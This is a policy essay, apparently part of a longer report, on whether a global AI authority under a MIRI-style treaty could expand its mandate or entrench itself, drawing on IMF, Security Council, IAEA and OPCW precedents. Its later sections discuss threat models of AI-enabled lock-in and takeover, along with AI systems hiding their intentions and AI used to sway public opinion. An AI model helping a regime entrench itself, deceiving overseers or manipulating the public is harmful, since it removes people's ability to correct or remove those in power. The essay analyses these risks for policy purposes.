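Governments created the IMF in 1944 to keep exchange rates stable and to lend money. Its founding articles said nothing about attaching policy conditions to loans. In the early years the United States blocked lending until the IMF demanded guarantees from borrowers. Conditions became routine during the 1950s, but members gave the conditions a clear legal basis only in 1969.

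Peru's loan agreements show how the demands grew. According to Babb and Buira, the first agreement, in 1954, was two pages long and had no explicit targets. The 1963 agreement was six pages long and set limits on government finances and the money supply. The 1993 agreement was thirteen pages long and also required Peru to privatise companies, open itself to trade and deregulate its labour law.

The most important change came in the 1980s, when the IMF began to specify how governments should meet its targets. Until then it might tell a government to reduce its deficit, but the government could choose which taxes to raise or what spending to cut. The new "structural" conditions also required specific measures, such as selling a state company. Babb and Buira report that the average programme had two binding structural conditions in 1987 and sixteen in 1997. During the Asian financial crisis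 of the late 1990s, Indonesia's programmes had as many as 140 structural commitments of all kinds.

IMF officials also gained more discretion. They increasingly required governments to act before receiving any money, and these preconditions did not need formal approval from the IMF's board. The average loan had fewer than one precondition in the late 1980s and more than five in the late 1990s. Most governments missed at least one of their formal targets and so needed a waiver, and the board usually followed the staff's advice on who should get one. Borrowers therefore had good reason to please the staff on matters that the agreement did not cover.

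Babb and Buira think the US Treasury was the main cause of the structural conditions. In 1985 its secretary, James Baker, called on the IMF to help free up markets and strengthen private business. Later conditions, such as measures against terrorist financing, had little to do with the IMF staff's expertise, so the staff are unlikely to have thought of them first. Buira worked for the secretariat of the G24, a group of developing countries that often criticises the IMF, so he was not a neutral observer. But some of the IMF's own veterans also objected. Joseph Gold, who had long run its legal department, said that neither logic nor law gave the IMF jurisdiction over economic growth, which counts against the view that officials always want more power.

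Public criticism reversed some of this growth, but not for long. Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016), in *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, collected 55,465 conditions from loans to 131 countries. The average number of structural conditions per borrower per year peaked at about sixteen in 1998–99. The IMF then promised to ask for less, and the average fell to around twelve, dropped sharply in 2008, and was back at 12.1 in 2014. That year its managing director, Christine Lagarde, said of structural adjustment, "We don't do that any more". She was right about one part of it, since no condition in the last ten years of the data required a country to let capital move freely across its borders.

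These counts are a rough measure, because privatising a company and introducing a new tax count equally. They also cover only countries that borrowed. Mauritania was in IMF programmes for 25 of the 30 years and received 1,058 conditions, while China had a single one-year loan with 28. In the mid-2000s so few countries wanted to borrow that the IMF had to lay off staff. Even with a longer list of conditions, the IMF's power over a country still depended on how badly that country needed money and whether it could borrow elsewhere.

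### The World Bank

The World Bank began by financing reconstruction after the Second World War, and its first loan, in 1947, went to France. It later moved into schools, health and the fight against corruption. Its founding articles allow it to consider only economic matters in its decisions, but around 1990 its chief lawyer advised that bad government could count as an economic matter if it had direct economic effects.

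Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the World Bank, made "mission creep" a popular complaint with her 2001 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The World Bank's Mission Creep". According to an article reproduced by Global Policy Forum, she thought the Bank had replaced an operational mission with "an unachievable vision" of conquering global poverty. Her main fear was that nobody could manage an organisation with so many goals. An organisation that does too much badly is a serious problem, but it is a very different danger from one that nobody can resist.

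Sinclair (2015) argues that international organisations have often taken on new roles in the name of reform, and that the results can resemble colonial rule. In a later book, he describes how the World Bank and others used roles that no treaty had clearly given them to remake states on a broadly Western model. The countries being reformed rarely decide how far a mandate extends.

### Laws from the Security Council

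The UN Security Council gained a more coercive power after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It had previously used its binding powers mostly against particular countries or groups in particular conflicts. On 28 September it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them a safe haven. The resolution had no end date. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four countries had ratified before the attacks, so the Council's fifteen members bound every state to terms that most had not accepted. The resolution also did not define terrorism, which made it easier for governments to use the laws they passed under it against their opponents.

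The council did this again in April 2004, after investigators exposed a network that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had used to sell nuclear technology. Resolution 1540 ordered all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Pakistan, then a council member, objected that the council should not legislate for the world, but voted for the resolution. The committee that oversees the resolution was supposed to last two years, but the council has repeatedly renewed the committee's mandate, most recently until 2032.

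The UN Security Council imposed a general law against terrorism on all states without an amendment to the UN Charter, by deciding that terrorism anywhere was a threat to peace. It has passed very few general laws of this kind since, partly because its five permanent members seldom agree. Its later sanctions on individuals led to court challenges. But states that oppose such a law cannot escape it by refusing to sign.

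### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gained wider inspection powers because its earlier powers had failed. Under its standard agreement from the early 1970s, inspectors mainly checked the material that a country had declared, so they missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

The agency's lawyers divided the proposed improvements into those that existing agreements already allowed and those that needed new permission. The first group, which inspectors could start using in 1995, included taking swabs for traces of nuclear material at places they were already entitled to visit. For the second group, the agency's board approved a model treaty in May 1997, the Additional Protocol, which each country could accept or reject. A country that accepts it must report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of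 sensitive equipment, and admit inspectors to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. Brazil and Egypt have long declined to sign, and Iran twice applied it for a few years and then stopped. Countries' freedom to refuse leaves gaps in exactly the places that worry inspectors most, so supporters of a strict AI treaty would be reluctant to copy it. But that freedom also meant that the agency could not give itself the new powers.

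The job advertisements Liu examined suggest that about 60 percent of the International Atomic Energy Agency's work concerns energy, and much of the rest is in fields such as health and farming. The agency's 1956 statute already told it to promote the peaceful uses of atomic energy, so this other work does not show mission creep. Using radiation to develop better seeds also gives the agency's inspectors no power over anyone.

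### Mandates that stayed narrow

Courts sometimes refuse to let an organisation widen its role. In 1993 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The WHO's own lawyer had repeatedly warned them that they were not entitled to ask, and the court declined to answer because the question fell outside the organisation's role.

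In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice refused, by eleven votes to three, to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) whether using nuclear weapons was legal. It explained that international organisations, unlike states, have only the powers that states give them for particular purposes, which lawyers call the principle of speciality. The court accepted that the WHO could prepare for the medical effects of a nuclear attack, but said this work would be the same whether or not the attack was legal. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, arguing that the WHO was right to ask about the greatest man-made threat to human health.

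The ruling shows that implied powers have limits, but this was an easy case. Arms control already belonged to other parts of the UN, and the General Assembly had asked a very similar question, which the Court answered the same day. If an AI authority claimed a new power over AI, perhaps no other organisation would have a better claim to the subject. The Court also took three years to reply, which did little harm because the WHO only wanted legal advice.

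The OPCW's job has changed little since 1997. It checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and do not make more. The treaty lists the chemicals and quantities that guide routine inspections, so inspectors have little room to add new targets. Any member can block a formal amendment by voting against it.

The OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, has expanded its mandate in one major way, and it did so without a treaty amendment. The Security Council had been investigating who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, but Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify the attackers. Russia argued that this required an amendment, which it could have blocked, but the majority treated it as an ordinary decision. The new investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. They cannot punish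 the attackers they identify, so even this disputed expansion gave the OPCW very little power to coerce.

### Which kinds of growth are dangerous

People who write about mission creep choose organisations that grew, so the famous cases do not show how common it is. Some bodies have lost powers. Euratom's monopoly on nuclear fuel weakened in practice, and governments removed most of the Seabed Authority's privileges before it could use them. Liu's study is less selective, but it measures which subjects organisations work on, so it would not detect a change in their power to give orders.

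| Body | What grew | Who approved it | Could the affected countries refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | Conditions on loans | Its staff and board, with American encouragement | Yes, if they could do without the money |
| World Bank | The subjects it worked on | Its management and board | Yes, if they could do without the money |
| Security Council | Laws that bind every state | Its fifteen members | No |
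| IAEA | Inspectors' information and access | Its board, then each country | Yes |
| OPCW | Naming those behind chemical attacks in Syria | A vote of its members | No, but its findings do not compel anyone |

The best warning sign in these cases is that a few governments or officials can extend a body's powers over countries that have not agreed and cannot get out. Only the Security Council fully fits, though the IMF came close when a country was desperate for money. A body's powers are more likely to grow when a strong member supports the growth, and the growth is more dangerous when that member does not have to live with the results. The United States, for example, pressed for structural conditions that it had no prospect of having to accept itself. Vague wording also makes powers easier to extend, but it matters less on its own, since the WHO has an extremely broad purpose and can force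 almost nobody to do anything.

By these standards, the MIRI agreement is highly vulnerable to having its mandate widened, because its two founders could at first amend it for everyone and no other country could leave freely. The draft from If Anyone Builds It is safer in one respect, because any party can block an amendment. But the OPCW had a similar rule in 2018, and its members still found another way to widen its role.

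The Security Council could bypass the amendment rules of either treaty. With nine votes and no veto, it could declare uncontrolled AI a threat to peace and order all states, including those that had refused to join, to obey the authority's limits. This would require no new legal theory, because resolution 1373 already imposed much of an unpopular treaty on every state.

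## How limits on frontier AI could spread to ordinary AI use

An AI authority might have to widen its powers to keep doing its original job, because the technology it regulates keeps changing. Its chip limit could fall until it covered home computers. A ban on research could reach ordinary scientists, and rules about training models could extend to their use. A power to block dangerous output could become a power over speech or economic policy. The MIRI draft already contains a research ban and a way to lower the chip limit, and it anticipates controls on use if AI becomes more dangerous. None of the treaty drafts gives an authority power over speech, though the MIRI draft's economic powers are broader than they appear.

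### How better methods lower the chip limit

The MIRI draft lets anyone keep sixteen H100s without monitoring. An H100's top speed is 10^15 operations a second, but chips typically reach about half their top speed during training. Sixteen H100s would therefore need about four years to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume a less precise number format, in which the chip runs twice as fast.

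Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. To keep that ability equally hard to reach, the authority would have to lower the chip limit at the same rate. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, as the MIRI draft assumes, the limit would drop from 16 chips to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study, and newer estimates differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running models of a fixed ability, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate is meant to include the later stages of training, which the 2024 study left out. *A Rosetta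 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median near tenfold by comparing individual models, but from very little data. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, gives an overall estimate of about 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

The table shows how many H100s would be needed to do what sixteen can do today, in the same amount of time. The last column assumes that a top gaming card has about a fifth of an H100's processing power.

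| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until one gaming card is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (2024 study) | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 4.0 years |
| 3.2-fold (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*) | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.7 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 1.9 years |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 1.5 years |

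Home computers will probably take longer than these times to reach a dangerous level of compute, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below the level where they expect danger. If danger starts at a hundred times the ceiling, home computers would take about four more years to reach it if their compute grows threefold a year, or two more if it grows tenfold.

Methods also seem to improve more slowly for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of progress may have reduced the compute needed only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP, compared with thousands of times at the frontier. A gaming card running for a year could do about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would benefit more than a run of 10^16 FLOP. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public methods and data of each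 year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these gains are about 44-fold, or a little less than twofold a year.

But progress may be speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict text after the first stage of training. Loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of this, so the figure can't be converted directly into a rate for the table.

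Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on ability would not need to be lowered over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. A bigger difficulty is that an authority cannot measure the loss of a model it does not know about, so it would still have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

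Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could refuse to extend an emergency cut in the chip limit beyond thirty days. Refusing would be hard if the authority's experts were warning that sixteen chips had become dangerous. Scher and colleagues already mention eight chips as a possible lower limit, although they think clusters of fewer than a hundred chips may be quite difficult to find.

### From machines to ideas

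Scher and colleagues want to stop this decline by banning the research that causes it. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on compute alone would fail because steady progress would eventually make home computers dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and write that monitoring them is "certainly not morally desirable" even if it works.

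They also worry about sudden discoveries. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as about two years of ordinary progress would. Another approach to AI might need few chips from the start, which would make the chip limit useless.

The argument is consistent, but the ban it supports would protect people's home computers by controlling what researchers may study and publish. A ban on algorithms alone would miss most of the progress, because in Patel and Han's tests, better data saved about three times as much compute as better model designs. The MIRI draft's definition of frontier methods includes choosing and generating training data, so someone who cleans up large collections of text for a search engine might have to ask the authority whether the work is legal.

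The number of people monitored could also grow. Besides the roughly 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, Scher and colleagues count about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and around a million who work for the main chip companies. They suggest that states willing to pay for it could extend monitoring to chip engineers, though monitoring the companies would be cheaper.

Governments have controlled ideas in this way before. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the Constitution permits such a law. The United States also controlled encryption as a military technology until 1996. That change shows that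 a government can relax such controls, but encryption now protects ordinary online shopping, which shows how hard it is to tell early on which research matters only for weapons.

The United States or China could veto the authority's decisions about which topics to ban. National parliaments could also refuse to enact a ban, because it relies on each country to punish its own researchers. An American court might strike down such a law as a violation of free speech. Researchers in a dictatorship outside the council would have none of these protections.

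### From training models to using them

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why a single dangerous model would change what an authority has to monitor. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the best downloadable models take up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size fits on the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. If such a model were dangerous, the authority would have to lower the chip limit again, even if training methods had stopped improving.

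Deleting the model would not solve the problem. Developers make many copies of the weights during training and store them on different machines, so a developer could not prove to a rival country that every copy was gone.

Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help build another model that could, or do either after somebody modified it. A very good AI research assistant might therefore qualify even if it could not hurt anyone directly. His plan, published in August 2026, still lets people run existing models because he does not think they meet this definition. But a government that thought the newest models could already automate AI research would want controls on use immediately.

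Barnett describes two kinds of control. Inspectors could check that chips run only approved models, which would reveal the model but not necessarily what people asked it. They could also look for forbidden tasks, such as work on biological weapons or AI research, which would mean examining what users do. Checking only the model is much better for privacy, but it would take a model away from everyone if a few people could misuse it, so hospitals and companies that relied on the model might prefer checks on users. Many AI companies already scan requests for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon. At first, an international authority might ask only for the results of those scans.

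A dangerous model is easiest to refuse before anyone trains it. Today the company mostly decides whether to train it, while under the MIRI draft American and Chinese inspectors would decide for training runs below the ceiling. After training, the decision would be whether to allow controls on its use. The draft lets its technical body expand the definition of dangerous AI activities, so these controls might not need a formal amendment. The United States or China could veto the controls, but would then have to accept that people could run a dangerous model unobserved.

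### From dangerous output to speech and economic policy

One fear is that an authority could later control speech. Software that scans people's requests for signs of biological weapons work could scan for something else if officials changed the list of forbidden uses. They would likely add political persuasion. Scher and colleagues include propaganda among the dangers of advanced AI, and Barnett worries that AI companies will use their own systems to turn the public against limits. None of them proposes censorship, but an authority that treated persuasion as a catastrophic risk would have to distinguish it from ordinary politics, including arguments for abolishing the authority.

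China, one of the two governments on the MIRI draft's original council, already controls what AI systems say about politics. Its 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The United States could veto any attempt to apply such rules through the authority. A warning sign would be the first addition to the list for a reason other than mass casualties.

The MIRI draft already includes economic powers. Its council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and a "modest expansion for approved applications". This limit is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. But it would also affect how quickly banks, hospitals and film studios could adopt AI, and the council would have to decide whose applications to approve. The technical body could also let developers exceed the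 training ceiling for self-driving cars, medicine and other uses that the Director-General considered safe. Other industries would probably lobby for the same treatment.

Members of the agreement would need the authority's permission to sell non-member countries any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones as well as AI chips. The limits on frontier AI would therefore affect everyday electronics in those countries from the beginning.

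Scher and colleagues also suggest that world leaders might want progress on unemployment, concentration of power and misuse before they lift the restrictions. A long pause would give governments time to work on these problems. But unemployment never disappears completely, so this condition could keep the restrictions in place long after researchers had learned to make superintelligence safe. Governments could refuse to include it when negotiating the treaty. Later, either founding member could cite unemployment to block the end of the restrictions.

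### Whether early limits prevent harsher ones

Barnett responds to fears that controls will expand by arguing that waiting would make the expansion worse. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. If governments delay, smuggling and legal sales will spread chips more widely, and somebody may train a model that forces governments to control AI use. Nobody knows how to recognise the last safe moment to act, so he recommends starting early with measures that do not stop AI development, such as tracking chips and making companies report what their models can do.

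Preventing a dangerous model takes less intrusion than controlling one after release. Prevention mostly means inspecting large buildings, while control could mean inspecting any room with a few chips in it. This is a good argument for early limits if such a model is likely. But if new models turn out to be manageable, governments would never have needed the more intrusive controls, and early limits on training would have held back useful AI for little benefit.

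The argument is weaker for falling thresholds. Barnett himself expects governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. A training limit that starts early would therefore still lead to control over ideas unless it lasted only a few months.

Some of his preparatory measures would also affect ordinary users. He suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and having them rent computing power from large data centres, where governments could monitor it more easily. New chips would work only if their location could be verified. He acknowledges that the infrastructure for slowing AI is "largely the same" as that for halting it. Early measures could therefore reduce the need for harsh controls but also make them easier to introduce. Governments could reduce that risk by starting with large data centres and reports from the biggest developers,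 and by requiring a separate vote before restricting small buyers or research.

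## Whether a global AI authority could be undone

A captured or overgrown authority would do much less harm if its members could close it. Governments close international organisations fairly often. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied 561 of them founded since 1815 and found that 218, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. Some dissolved formally or reached the end of a fixed-term treaty, and wars between members destroyed others. Organisations that still exist may also do little. Julia Gray, another political scientist, found in 2018 that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest were dead or "zombies", which still operated but achieved little.

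Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading immediate reason that such organisations end. Organisations were most likely to end if they were new, had few members or lacked a central structure. An AI authority founded by two governments would therefore be fragile at first. Recruiting most of the world's governments and hiring a large central staff would help it enforce a ban, but would also make it harder to close.

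Leaving an international body is even easier than closing one. In January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to stop participating in and funding 66 international bodies, including 31 that are part of the United Nations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). In September the United States also left GRECO, a European anti-corruption group it had belonged to since 2000. Lee's *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026) reports that only Russia and Belarus had left before. But the country does not seem ready to leave the United Nations altogether, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026). American exits are also not always final. NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations* (2026) notes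 that the current withdrawal from UNESCO is the third, so the United States must have rejoined twice.

International organisations rarely collapse because one member leaves. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, found that a single exit may make no difference but that several raise the risk of collapse. When the dominant country in a region left, the remaining members sometimes responded by reforming the organisation, which then lasted longer. But an agreement to stop superintelligence would collapse if either the United States or China left.

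### What made leaving possible

Governments could leave these bodies and manage without them because they had kept their own armies, taxes and officials, while the organisations depended on contributions and borrowed staff. When Japan and Germany announced in 1933 that they were leaving the League of Nations, the League had no troops to stop them. Its remaining members voted to dissolve it in April 1946 and gave its property to the United Nations.

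Leaving was much harder when a strong member was willing to fight to keep an organisation together. On 1 November 1956 Hungary's government announced it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. Soviet troops overthrew that government within days. The members dissolved the pact only in 1991, after the Soviet leadership had given up using force to preserve it.

The strongest members of the MIRI agreement could likewise attack a country that left and then tried to build forbidden AI. Whether most countries could escape the agreement would therefore depend on the United States and China, and it would probably end if those two fell out.

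### How past tyrannies ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian world government, one that tries to control every part of life, could last. In extracts from a draft, published by Econlib (2005), he observes that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or whether the world had been lucky.

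Caplan thinks the hardest problem for a totalitarian state is succession, because the next leader has to be as committed as the last. Foreign rivals make this harder, because to keep up with richer and freer countries, the regime has to let its future leaders learn about them, and what they learn can destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant of anything better. It would also face no foreign army. Caplan concluded that the two great dangers were political movement towards world government and any technology that solved the succession problem.

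A reader of the extracts replied that a world dictator could not use a foreign enemy as an excuse to claim extraordinary powers. This would help people resist a world government that was turning into a dictatorship, but it would help them much less in removing one that already had its police and prisons.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 percent if only one country remains. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork, and they are useful mainly for showing how much weight he gives to having countries outside such a government's control. An AI authority that left countries independent would have little effect on his estimate.

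Caplan also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for world government, and that uniting against a threat might be more dangerous than the threat itself. But he doubted that AI was much of a danger to anyone's life, and wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility (Econlib, 2008). Someone who takes superintelligence seriously could accept everything he says about tyranny and still disagree about which risk is worth running.

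*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts for many thousands of years below 1 percent. In an illustrative calculation, the researcher Stephen Clare assumed a 10 percent chance that somebody invents an AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage, a 3 percent chance that the owner is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1 percent chance that the regime can then entrench itself forever. Multiplying these gives a chance of 0.003 percent, or about one in 33,000.

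The last of Clare's three numbers, the chance that a regime with such an AI would entrench itself, is the most disputed. If it were 50 percent, the result would be fifty times higher, or about one in 670. The 3 percent also looks low, given that one of the two leading AI powers is a one-party state.

### How AGI could preserve a government's goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that a government with AGI could overcome the problems that ended earlier tyrannies. Lock-in means a state of affairs that those living under it can no longer change. Their argument has three steps:

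1. The government stores its goals without losing any detail. It can keep many exact copies of a digital file and correct errors by comparing them. It can also store an AI system that understands the founders' wishes, and consult it when a new question arises, as people consult a court.
2. AI systems carry out these goals. They do not age or retire, so there is no succession. If one begins to drift from its original aims, the others can detect this and replace it with a stored copy.
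3. The government protects itself. It spreads its machines over many places so that no single disaster destroys them all, and it has enough force to defeat any rival or rebellion.

Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and let it defend itself. It would be the most extreme form of an international AI authority.

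Storing the goals is the easiest step to believe. Suppose the government keeps five copies of a file, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of an error at a given position before the next check. If the errors are independent, a majority vote restores the original unless at least three copies fail at the same position. The chance of that is about 10 × 0.001^3, or one in 100 million. With seven copies, it is about one in 29 billion.

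The second step assumes that people can make AGI reliably pursue the goals they give it, which researchers do not yet know how to do. Without this ability, a ruler who handed the army to AI might lose power to the AI. The third step assumes that the institution already dominates the world, so the argument covers how it could stay in power but not how it would get there. Finnveden and colleagues also claim only that the scenario would be technically feasible, not that anyone is likely to bring it about.

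Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, supplies much of the missing detail. But nobody has run even a small institution in this way, so the second and third steps are untested.

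### What a small change in yearly risk does

An order can last for a very long time without being indestructible. If it has the same chance p of ending each year, it survives n years with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of ending each year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 37 percent | 0.004 percent | Almost never |
| 0.1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 0.005 percent |
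| 0.01 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |

If a dictator could cut the regime's yearly chance of collapse from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, a regime that would probably fall within a century would instead probably last a thousand years. AI might lower the chance this much by removing several ordinary causes of collapse, such as a disputed succession or a mutiny, without making the regime invulnerable.

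Nobody knows the real yearly chance that the order would end, and this uncertainty makes very long survival more likely than an average suggests. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The average is about 0.5 percent, and an order with that yearly chance would have only a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. The correct figure is about 45 percent, because the order would very likely last that long if its yearly chance of ending were 0.01 percent. If the order survived a century, the probability that the lower chance is the real one would rise from 50 to 73 percent.

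How easily members can close an authority also affects the danger of capture. If an authority has a 1 percent chance each year of being captured and a 2 percent chance of being closed, the chance that capture comes first is about one in three. If the yearly chance of closing falls to 0.1 percent, the chance that capture comes first rises to about 91 percent. An authority that is easy to close is therefore safer from capture, even if nobody ever reforms it, but less likely to outlast the danger it was created to prevent.

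### A tyranny with its own AI

A joint project with a monopoly on superintelligence would be the body most likely to entrench itself, because it might no longer need soldiers, taxpayers or officials from its member states. 80,000 Hours explains how AI could protect such a body from each of the forces that have brought down tyrannies. Better weapons could defeat foreign rivals, while surveillance and lie detection could expose conspirators before they organised. An AI could keep following a dictator's orders after the dictator died.

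80,000 Hours mentions that AI might also strengthen resistance, for example by making it easier to share information. Whether it would depends on who has the technology. A government with the only superintelligence and most of the world's chips would have a large advantage over people using ordinary phones and older models.

A more hopeful reply is that an institution could preserve good rules as easily as bad ones. The argument in *AGI and lock-in* applies to many different goals, so the founders could tell their AI systems to hold elections, protect free speech and obey a vote to shut the project down. These rules would have to be in place before the project gained its lead. A rule that seemed fair to the founders might also look terrible two centuries later, so even a well-meaning project would need to let later generations change almost everything.

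### A ban that nobody lifts

People also fear that a ban on advanced AI might never end. Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire* refers readers to the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) for part of the case against a pause. Both took part in a 2023 debate whose participants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, could not agree on what "pause" meant. Matthew Barnett discussed a pause with no fixed end.

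He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable expiry date. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, keep extending a temporary ban, or regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors to shut for three months, then phased out nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023.

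He expects governments to extend an AI ban by default, because nobody can prove that a new system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. Lifting the ban might also look more dangerous each year, since developers could suddenly train much larger models with the chips that had accumulated. The MIRI draft would reduce that danger by limiting chip production and research as well as training, but a government would then have more restrictions to undo.

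Some moratoriums have ended quickly. Scientists paused certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines soon after a 1975 conference. Matthew Barnett contrasts this with nuclear testing, where a 1958 moratorium led to a lasting treaty in 1963. But the Soviet Union broke that moratorium in 1961, so temporary bans can also collapse.

Commercial whaling is a closer precedent for an international authority. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a pause that would begin a few years later, and promised to reconsider it by 1990. The pause is still in force because ending it requires a three-quarters majority. Norway lodged an objection and kept hunting, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. The temporary ban became indefinite, but determined countries could escape it by objecting or leaving. The MIRI agreement would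 prevent countries from escaping in either of these ways.

Matthew Barnett's own argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI ban would last. A country that broke it might become extremely rich, and governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though those offer much smaller rewards. He thinks a ban could last more than a few decades only under something like a global police state. Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI policy, replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted such a state. If he is right, pushing for a pause adds little to the risk of tyranny.

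That reply is convincing while governments can still choose. It is weaker if they build up surveillance gradually, closing one small gap in the ban at a time, because they may never face a clear choice between the pause and their freedom. As another way out, the debater David Manheim suggested keeping dangerous systems illegal but allowing particular kinds of AI as experts showed them to be safe. Governments could then loosen the ban gradually instead of ending it all at once.

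A ban of twenty or thirty years could still do serious harm if AI would have cured diseases in that time, and lifting it later would not help those who had already died. Permanent stagnation is much less likely, and Matthew Barnett himself did not find it particularly plausible. Any later generation that kept its factories and libraries could start building AI again, but people living under a tyranny armed with superintelligence might never get a chance to change course.

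### Whether a ban withholds the means of permanence

An authority that only prevented superintelligence would not have the advanced AI that most worries Finnveden and colleagues. Its inspectors and directors would be people, who retire, quarrel and change their minds, and it would depend on governments for money and force. Nothing about it would reduce its yearly chance of being closed to 0.01 percent, so supporters of a ban can reasonably say that their authority would be easier to undo than a joint project.

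This defence works only while the authority and its strongest members obey their own ban. The authority's technical staff would know more than almost anyone about where the chips were and which research was dangerous. If the United States and China used that knowledge to turn the ban into a joint monopoly, the other members would have much less time to close the authority than they would have expected from its earlier weakness.

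Existing AI could also make an authority harder to remove. A government does not need AGI to search millions of intercepted messages for signs of a plot, and the MIRI draft would let people keep using the models they already had. These systems could help a human ruler stay in power for decades, though they could not run a country by themselves for a thousand years. The ban would also keep the ruler's opponents from building anything better.

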